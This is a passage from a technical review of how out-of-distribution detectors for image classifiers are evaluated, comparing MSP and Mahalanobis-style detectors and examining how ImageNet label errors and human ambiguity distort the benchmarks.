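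An 18-point lead over MSP is much larger than the gain of less than one point on ImageNet-OOD. The measures differ, but the classifiers probably matter more, since Müller and Hein included many transformers and other recent networks. Many of these classifiers had also been pretrained on the larger ImageNet, which contains the categories in SSB-hard, so those classes were not entirely new to them. Pretraining can't explain the whole lead, because a SwinV2-B trained only on the standard 1,000 classes still had an FPR95 of 40.1% with Mahalanobis++, compared with 62.4% with MSP.

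Differences in style between the test sets and ImageNet may still account for some of the change in ranking. The new-class images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* come from ImageNet's validation set. On this test set, a Mahalanobis-family detector was best or within 2.3 points of the best with every classifier, but no detector had an FPR95 below 64.4%.

Müller and Hein count every validation image as one to keep, so their results don't show whether Mahalanobis++ catches wrong answers on known classes. Shin and Kim tested exactly that in October 2026, and the two studies appear to share a trained ViT-B/16. The middle column below is the average FPR95 on the five new-class sets, and the last is the average AUROC for right against wrong answers on the 77 sets of altered or difficult images:

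| Detector | New-class images kept | Right against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.5% | 85.4% |
| fDBD | 36.4% | 81.5% |
| Energy score | 33.7% | 77.4% |
| ViM | 26.9% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 28.3% | 45.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.7% | 42.3% |
| KNN | 54.3% | 49.4% |

The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other, apart from KNN, which does badly at both tasks. Mahalanobis lets through little more than half as many new-class images as MSP. But its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is below 50%, so on altered images it scores a wrong answer higher than a right one more often than not. Dividing by the length of the features barely helps with this network.

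The failure is less extreme with two recent convolutional networks. Mahalanobis++ reached 80.2% with ConvNeXt-B, compared with 85.3% for MSP, and 78.6% with EfficientNet-B4, compared with 83.2% for MSP.

Other detectors sometimes beat MSP in comparisons of this kind. One is fDBD, which measures how close an image's features are to the classifier's decision boundaries. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, it beat MSP with three of Shin and Kim's five main classifiers, for example by 85.6% to 82.7% with ViT-B/16. TrustScore, which compares an image with the training images of each class, matched or beat MSP in 130 of 385 tests by Shin and Kim's main measure. That was the best record of any detector that doesn't build on the softmax probabilities. The 2022 finding that MSP is hard to beat at catching wrong answers on known classes therefore still holds, with some exceptions.

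Neither study tests both kinds of image together. Li, Sha and colleagues tested both with DeiT-B and found that a second score improved on MSP mainly for far new classes. The figures for ViT-B/16 also allow a rough comparison on ordinary photographs. This classifier is 84.5% accurate, so it mislabels 15.5 of every 100 known-class images. Suppose a test adds 100 images of new classes, and each detector keeps 95 of the 100 known-class images.

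In the best case for MSP, all five known-class images it rejects are misclassified. It then keeps 10.5 misclassified images and 46.5 new-class images, for a total of 57 mistakes. In the worst case for Mahalanobis, it rejects five correctly classified images and keeps all 15.5 misclassified images and 25.7 new-class images, for a total of about 46 mistakes. At these thresholds, Mahalanobis therefore makes fewer mistakes than MSP, however badly it handles the misclassified images.

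With only 10 new-class images, MSP would make at least 15 mistakes and Mahalanobis between 13 and 23, so either could make fewer. Basing the threshold only on images the classifier gets right would also help MSP, and so would altered images, since the classifier gets more of them wrong. But when a classifier is accurate and new classes are common, a detector that is poor at finding misclassified images can prevent more wrong answers than MSP.

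## How well dataset labels stand in for human judgement

Correctness-based evaluation needs a rule for which answers are correct. The detection error rate (DER) of Zhu and colleagues relies on the dataset's labels, but a person could want a detector to follow any of at least four rules:

- Keep answers that match the recorded label.
- Keep answers that careful annotators would accept after studying the image and the class definitions.
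- Keep answers on images that people find easy, and pass the hard images to a person.
- Keep answers that are right or that a person would forgive.

Four photographs are enough to show how these rules differ. Three come from *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed the apparent mistakes of a top ImageNet classifier. The fourth, of a viper, comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), and the classifier's answer to it is invented.

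| Recorded label | Classifier's answer | Recorded label | Careful annotators | Easy for people | Forgivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape player | Cassette | Reject | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Horned viper | Horned viper | Keep | Reject | Reject | Keep |
| Kuvasz | Great Pyrenees | Reject | Reject | Reject | Keep |
| Dough | Jigsaw puzzle | Reject | Reject | Keep | Reject |

Reviewers accepted "cassette" as a second valid label for an image of a tape player. A snake identified as a viper was a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to anyone but an expert. Annotators identified it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees are both large white dogs. In another image, pieces of dough are shaped a little like jigsaw pieces, but most people would still see dough.

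Other people might fill in the last two columns differently. The dough example also shows a weakness of judging by difficulty alone. Because that rule depends only on the image, it keeps an absurd answer if the image is easy.

### Early checks of ImageNet's labels

ImageNet's builders searched the web for each class name, and crowd workers confirmed that the photographs fitted it. The builders did not ask the workers to name what they saw, so a photograph approved as "desk" might also have fitted "keyboard".

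Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for ImageNet's validation images. They used classifiers' predictions to suggest labels and had people check which ones fitted. Recent classifiers' improvements were much smaller when measured with the new labels than with the old ones. Some classifiers now also predicted the new labels better than the old labels did. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and crowd workers to check them. Vasudevan and colleagues cite the Northcutt team's estimate that 5.83% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

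Vasudevan and colleagues examined the mistakes of an image classifier, a transformer with three billion parameters that matched 89.5% of the recorded labels. An earlier panel had listed every label it considered acceptable for 20,000 validation images, and by those lists the classifier was right 96.3% of the time. Five reviewers examined the 676 apparent mistakes that were left and decided that 298 of them, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the classifier was right, the accepted label was at fault, or the reviewers couldn't tell.

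Reviewers can also check a label more thoroughly than any ordinary user would. The classifier had labelled one yellow car a taxi, though only its colour suggested this. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of its taxis and accepted the label.

They called about 41% of the remaining mistakes major, meaning that someone who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong. The others were minor, like the confusion between the two white dogs. This split comes closest to measuring which mistakes people would forgive. Only about 155 of the 676 apparent mistakes were major, so fewer than a quarter of the answers that a detector "should" reject under the panel's lists would clearly alarm a person.

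This review covered only answers that disagreed with the accepted labels, so it could not find images on which the classifier and the label were wrong in the same way. Finding those requires someone to look at every image.

### ReImageNet: all 50,000 images again

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set and called the result ReImageNet. They trained seven annotators and gave each one groups of related classes, such as the 59 birds, so that nobody had to keep all 1,000 classes in mind. The annotators drew a box around each object of a known class that stood out at first sight. They had first tried to mark every visible object, but then the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. Detection programs and vision-language models suggested boxes and labels, which the annotators could ignore.

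The published counts sort the images as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded label is the only valid one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| The recorded label is valid, and so are others | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| The recorded label is wrong, but another known class is right | 4,150 | 8.3% |
| No known class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the recorded labels are wrong, which is the last two rows together.

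Their own labels are not final either. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, disagreed with the annotators on a set of difficult images, and the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. A second round of checking was still under way when the paper came out.

Careful annotators also disagree across projects. EVA-02, a large transformer that topped a popular ranking of ImageNet classifiers, is 96.3% accurate by one earlier set of careful labels and 84.7% by another. The two sets cover different images, but by ReImageNet's labels EVA-02 is about 91% accurate on both. Most of the gap must therefore come from the annotators' rules and choices. Anyone who replaces the recorded labels with careful human judgement still has to choose which annotators to follow.

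### What wrong labels do to the detection error rate

Leaving out the images with no known class, EVA-02 has an accuracy of 91.33% by the recorded labels and 91.38% by the new ones. This looks like good news for the recorded labels, but many individual verdicts change. The breakdown that Volkov and colleagues publish is detailed enough to work out a minimum:

| Images | Right answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become right |
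|---|---|---|
| Recorded label wrong, another known class right | At least 1,370 | 1,400 |
| No known class | 1,420 | 0 |
| Recorded label valid | 0 | Unknown |

The 1,400 are images on which EVA-02 gave a label that the new annotators accept in place of the recorded one. Its number of correct answers hardly changed, so about as many answers must have switched from correct to incorrect. The 1,420 follow from its 90.73% accuracy on all 50,000 images. To reach that accuracy, EVA-02 must have given the recorded label on about three-quarters of the images that show no known class.

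At least 4,190 verdicts therefore change, or 8.4% of the validation set. A detector that kept exactly the answers the new annotators accept would have a DER of at least 8.4% by the recorded labels. A detector that kept every answer would have a DER of 9.3%, EVA-02's error rate. By this measure, the ideal detector would look hardly better than no detector. It would look worse than no detector if EVA-02 named a valid object other than the recorded one in a few hundred of the 43,964 images in the bottom row.

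Label errors matter this much because EVA-02 makes so few mistakes. A ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the validation images wrong, so the same label errors would make up a smaller share of its mistakes.

Random errors would at least leave the ranking of detectors alone. If a wrong label reverses the verdict on each image with probability e, a detector with a true DER of D has an expected measured DER of

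D + e(1 − 2D)

With e at 8%, true DERs of 10% and 20% become 16.4% and 24.8%. The gap shrinks, but the better detector stays ahead.

ImageNet's label errors are not random. On images with no known class, EVA-02 predicted the recorded label most of the time, perhaps because the training photographs contain similar mistakes. Scoring against the recorded labels counts those predictions as correct, so it penalises a detector for flagging the unfamiliar object and may reward one that relies on the classifier's confidence. This could explain part of MSP's good record on ordinary photographs, although nobody seems to have recomputed the rankings with ReImageNet's labels.

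The choice of labels also affects comparisons between classifiers. GPT-5.4, a later model in the same series as GPT-4o, gains 5.1 percentage points from the new labels, and the vision-language model SigLIP 2 gains between two and three. Classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels gain at most 1.2. A system built on a vision-language model therefore has a worse DER with the recorded labels than it would with labels from careful annotators.

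The input-shift sets have label errors too. ImageNet-C reuses the ImageNet validation labels. For other sets, Volkov and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 contradict the label when they agree with each other. They subtracted the rate at which the two models are jointly wrong on ImageNet and estimated at least 436 wrong labels among ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images, 433 among ImageNet-A's 7,500 and 2,861 among ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889. They call these lower bounds, which assumes that the two models are jointly wrong no more often on difficult photographs and sketches than on ordinary pictures. That assumption is hard to believe for ImageNet-A, because its photographs were chosen for having fooled classifiers.

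### Fi-ImageNet-1k: new classes inside the validation set

In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues described *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a dataset that uses mistakes in ImageNet to test detectors. They built it from 2,597 validation images that the ReImageNet annotators had not assigned to any class. The annotators had marked 474 as showing no known class and 2,123 as uncertain.

For each image, the new team had a description by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original label. They also had the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and those that the ReImageNet annotators had often substituted for the original label. They worked in three stages:

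1. Two annotators independently decided whether the image showed a new class, showed a known class or was ambiguous. For a new class, they had to name it and make sure that no known class was visible anywhere in the picture.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict stood.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them to review the image. Unless all three reached the same verdict, they marked it ambiguous.

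This was the outcome:

| ReImageNet's verdict | New class | Known class | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known class | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

The 655 images in the final test set cover 522 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet. In 358 of the images, the object is a close relative of the labelled class, such as another breed or a near-identical instrument.

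Trained annotators had decided that the 474 images in the top row contained no known class, but a closer look showed that 42% of them did. Some of the 1,886 images that Volkov and colleagues count as having no known class probably contain one too, so the estimate that 8.4% of verdicts changed may be too high. Without those images, the minimum is still 5.5% of the validation set.

Rozumnyi and colleagues left out the 980 ambiguous images, much as ImageNet-OOD leaves out classes that people can't reliably tell apart. This makes the test cleaner, but a camera in use will still capture ambiguous scenes, and those may be where a user most wants the system to withhold a prediction.

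They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. These are some of the FPR95 results, in percent:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA-02 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 | 78.3 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Energy score | 88.9 | 74.5 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| ViM | 87.0 | 73.9 | 68.2 | 79.8 |
| KNN | 91.5 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 82.3 | 69.0 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
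| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2 | 70.5 | 65.0 | 64.4 |

Mahalanobis++ or its relative version, which also accounts for how far an image is from the training images as a whole, was best with six of the eight classifiers. In this table, the better of the two beats MSP by 5.5 to 15.8 points. Its lead over the next-best of the 21 detectors was much smaller, at 2.1 points with ResNet-50 and 2.8 with DINOv3. With only 655 images, each figure has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the ranking of the top detectors is uncertain.

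Vision-language models did better when they were given names for things outside the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each known class, such as similar species, and scored each image by how much of its similarity fell on the known names. With SigLIP 2, this lowered the FPR95 from 71.8% to 51.3%, and adding general dictionary words brought it to 51.2%, the lowest of any usable method. When they supplied the 522 correct names, it fell to 6.0%. The model can evidently tell a Denison barb from an electric ray when "Denison barb" is among the names it is given, but a developer doesn't know which names to supply.

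With EVA-02, the best detector has an FPR95 of 65.0% on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Part of the difference is due to selection, because *Fi-ImageNet-1k* contains only images of new classes that a crowd worker had mistaken for a known class. The result is therefore weak evidence of how detectors perform on new classes that look obviously different.

### Known classes in new-class test sets

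The opposite error, a known class in a set of supposedly new ones, is the one that Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for before they built NINCO. They also released the samples they had checked, without the images that showed a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran their 21 detectors with EVA-02 on both the full sets and these cleaned samples. The last two columns give the lowest FPR95 of any detector:

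| Test set | Images with a known class | Full set | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

On Textures and Places, more than half of the apparent errors disappear after cleaning. The cleaned samples contain only 153 to 383 images each, so the figures are rough.

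Labelling mistakes penalise better classifiers more. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an image of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognised the pole, which is a known class, and was confident enough for MSP to keep the answer. This counted as an error because the image was labelled out-of-distribution. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing with confidence, so MSP rejected its answer, which counted as correct.

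A correctness-based evaluation has the same fault if it counts every answer on a new-class set as wrong, as DER does. Suppose a classifier correctly names a known object in 40 of 100 Places images, and the detector keeps those 40 answers and rejects the other 60. Every decision is right, but DER counts the 40 kept answers as errors, so the DER on Places is 40%. Places is one of the eight sets that Zhu and colleagues average, so this alone would add five points to the detector's average DER, which is more than the gap between MSP and several of its rivals.

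### Images that people find hard

Testing the rule about difficulty requires many people to label the same image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and called the dataset CIFAR-10H. They found that ordinary classifiers' uncertainty doesn't match people's, but that training on these labels makes it match.

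Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared the human labels in CIFAR-10H with the predictions of eight networks. The people were unanimous on 35.7% of the images and the networks on 83.5%. On 50.4% of the images, the networks were unanimous but the people were not. The same was true of 33.5% of the images in a set of faces, each with up to ten human emotion labels.

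The 50.4% figure exaggerates how much people disagree, because a single slip among 50 people is enough to break unanimity. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the same human answers and found low label uncertainty on more than 80% of the images, so for most CIFAR-10 images the recorded label is a fair summary of what people say. The paper also found that as classifiers become more accurate, their remaining errors tend to be on images that people are less sure about.

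A better test is whether a classifier's uncertainty rises with human disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if uncertainty and disagreement put the images in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlations for confidence (the quantity MSP uses) and entropy were between 0.24 and 0.55 across the two datasets, so MSP picks up some of what people find ambiguous but misses much of it.

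No study appears to have ranked out-of-distribution detectors by whether people accept the answers they let through. The closest is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which compared 18 ways of estimating uncertainty with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One test measured how well each score followed disagreement among the annotators who had supplied the labels of Beyer and colleagues. Nearly all had rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was Mahalanobis, which had no correlation with human disagreement, although it was the best at detecting corrupted images. However, Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned it on the same corruptions, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

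Whether the Mahalanobis detector's result is a fault depends on what the detector is for. A score unaffected by human disagreement won't flag an ambiguous picture of a known class as a new class, which suits the botanists looking for new species. But it doesn't help someone who wants the system to flag an image for help when people would also hesitate over it.

### Whether people and classifiers fail on the same images

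If people and classifiers failed on the same images, human difficulty could serve as a guide to which answers to reject. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure of this, error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Two decision-makers who are both usually right will agree on most images by chance, so the measure corrects for that:

κ = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀), where c₀ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

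Error consistency (κ) measures how much more often a person and a classifier are both right or both wrong on an image than expected by chance, given their accuracies. Suppose each gets 90 of 100 images right. By chance, they would agree on 82%. If five of their ten errors fall on the same images, they agree on 90%, and κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If they share only one error, they agree on 82%, and κ is 0. Vasudevan and colleagues summarise the original results as showing that convolutional networks made very similar mistakes to one another, but that their consistency with people was only slightly above chance.

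Easy images produce too few errors for a good comparison, and unrecognisable ones produce only guesses. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore sorted test conditions by how hard people find them. They used an existing laboratory dataset in which people assigned pictures to 16 categories. It has 65 distorted conditions, such as a given level of blur or noise, with four participants in each. For each condition they computed

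Δ = (l̄_d − l̄_u) / s_u, with l = ln[a / (1 − a)]

where a is a participant's accuracy, l̄_d and l̄_u are the average values of l on distorted and undistorted images, and s_u is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. The logarithm spreads out accuracies that are bunched near 100%. On undistorted images the average l was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and s_u was 0.28. If all four participants scored 60% on a blurred set, l would be 0.41 and Δ would be about −6.2.

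This definition makes "out of distribution" a matter of human performance, with no reference to any classifier's training data. A statistical clustering of the Δ values gave four ranges:

| Range | People's accuracy | Classifiers whose errors are most like people's |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Close to normal | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately lower | Vision-language models and convolutional networks |
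| Far | Much lower | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme | No better than guessing | Not ranked |

The right-hand column follows the detailed results for 31 classifiers, which match the abstract, but the introduction swaps convolutional networks and vision transformers. To rank the classifiers, Xu and colleagues averaged error consistency with a measure of how often two decision-makers give the same wrong answer, then divided by the value for pairs of people. No classifier agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with one another. In the far range, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero for blur and for one kind of noise.

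Xu and colleagues compare classifiers with people but do not test any detectors. Their Δ describes a whole condition, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular blurred photo of a beagle is hard to recognise, and they had only four participants per condition. Their extreme range is still relevant to datasets like ImageNet-C. When people can only guess what a damaged picture shows, a classifier's answer may still match the original label, but nobody could confirm it by looking at the picture.

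### Asking people after deployment

When a system is in use, people can judge its images directly. Vishwakarma and colleagues (2024) use these judgements to set the detector's threshold. A person checks every image that the detector rejects and a small random sample of those it keeps. From these checks, the system estimates the share of out-of-distribution images getting through, with a margin for error, and lowers the threshold only as far as it can while keeping that share within a chosen limit, such as 5%. Bai and colleagues (2025) use human labels on a small selection of images from deployment to train both the classifier and the detector.

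In the threshold method, people report whether an image is out of distribution. The same procedure would work if they reported whether the classifier's answer was acceptable. The limit would then apply to the wrong answers that users object to, and the developer would not need a recorded label to stand in for the users' opinion.
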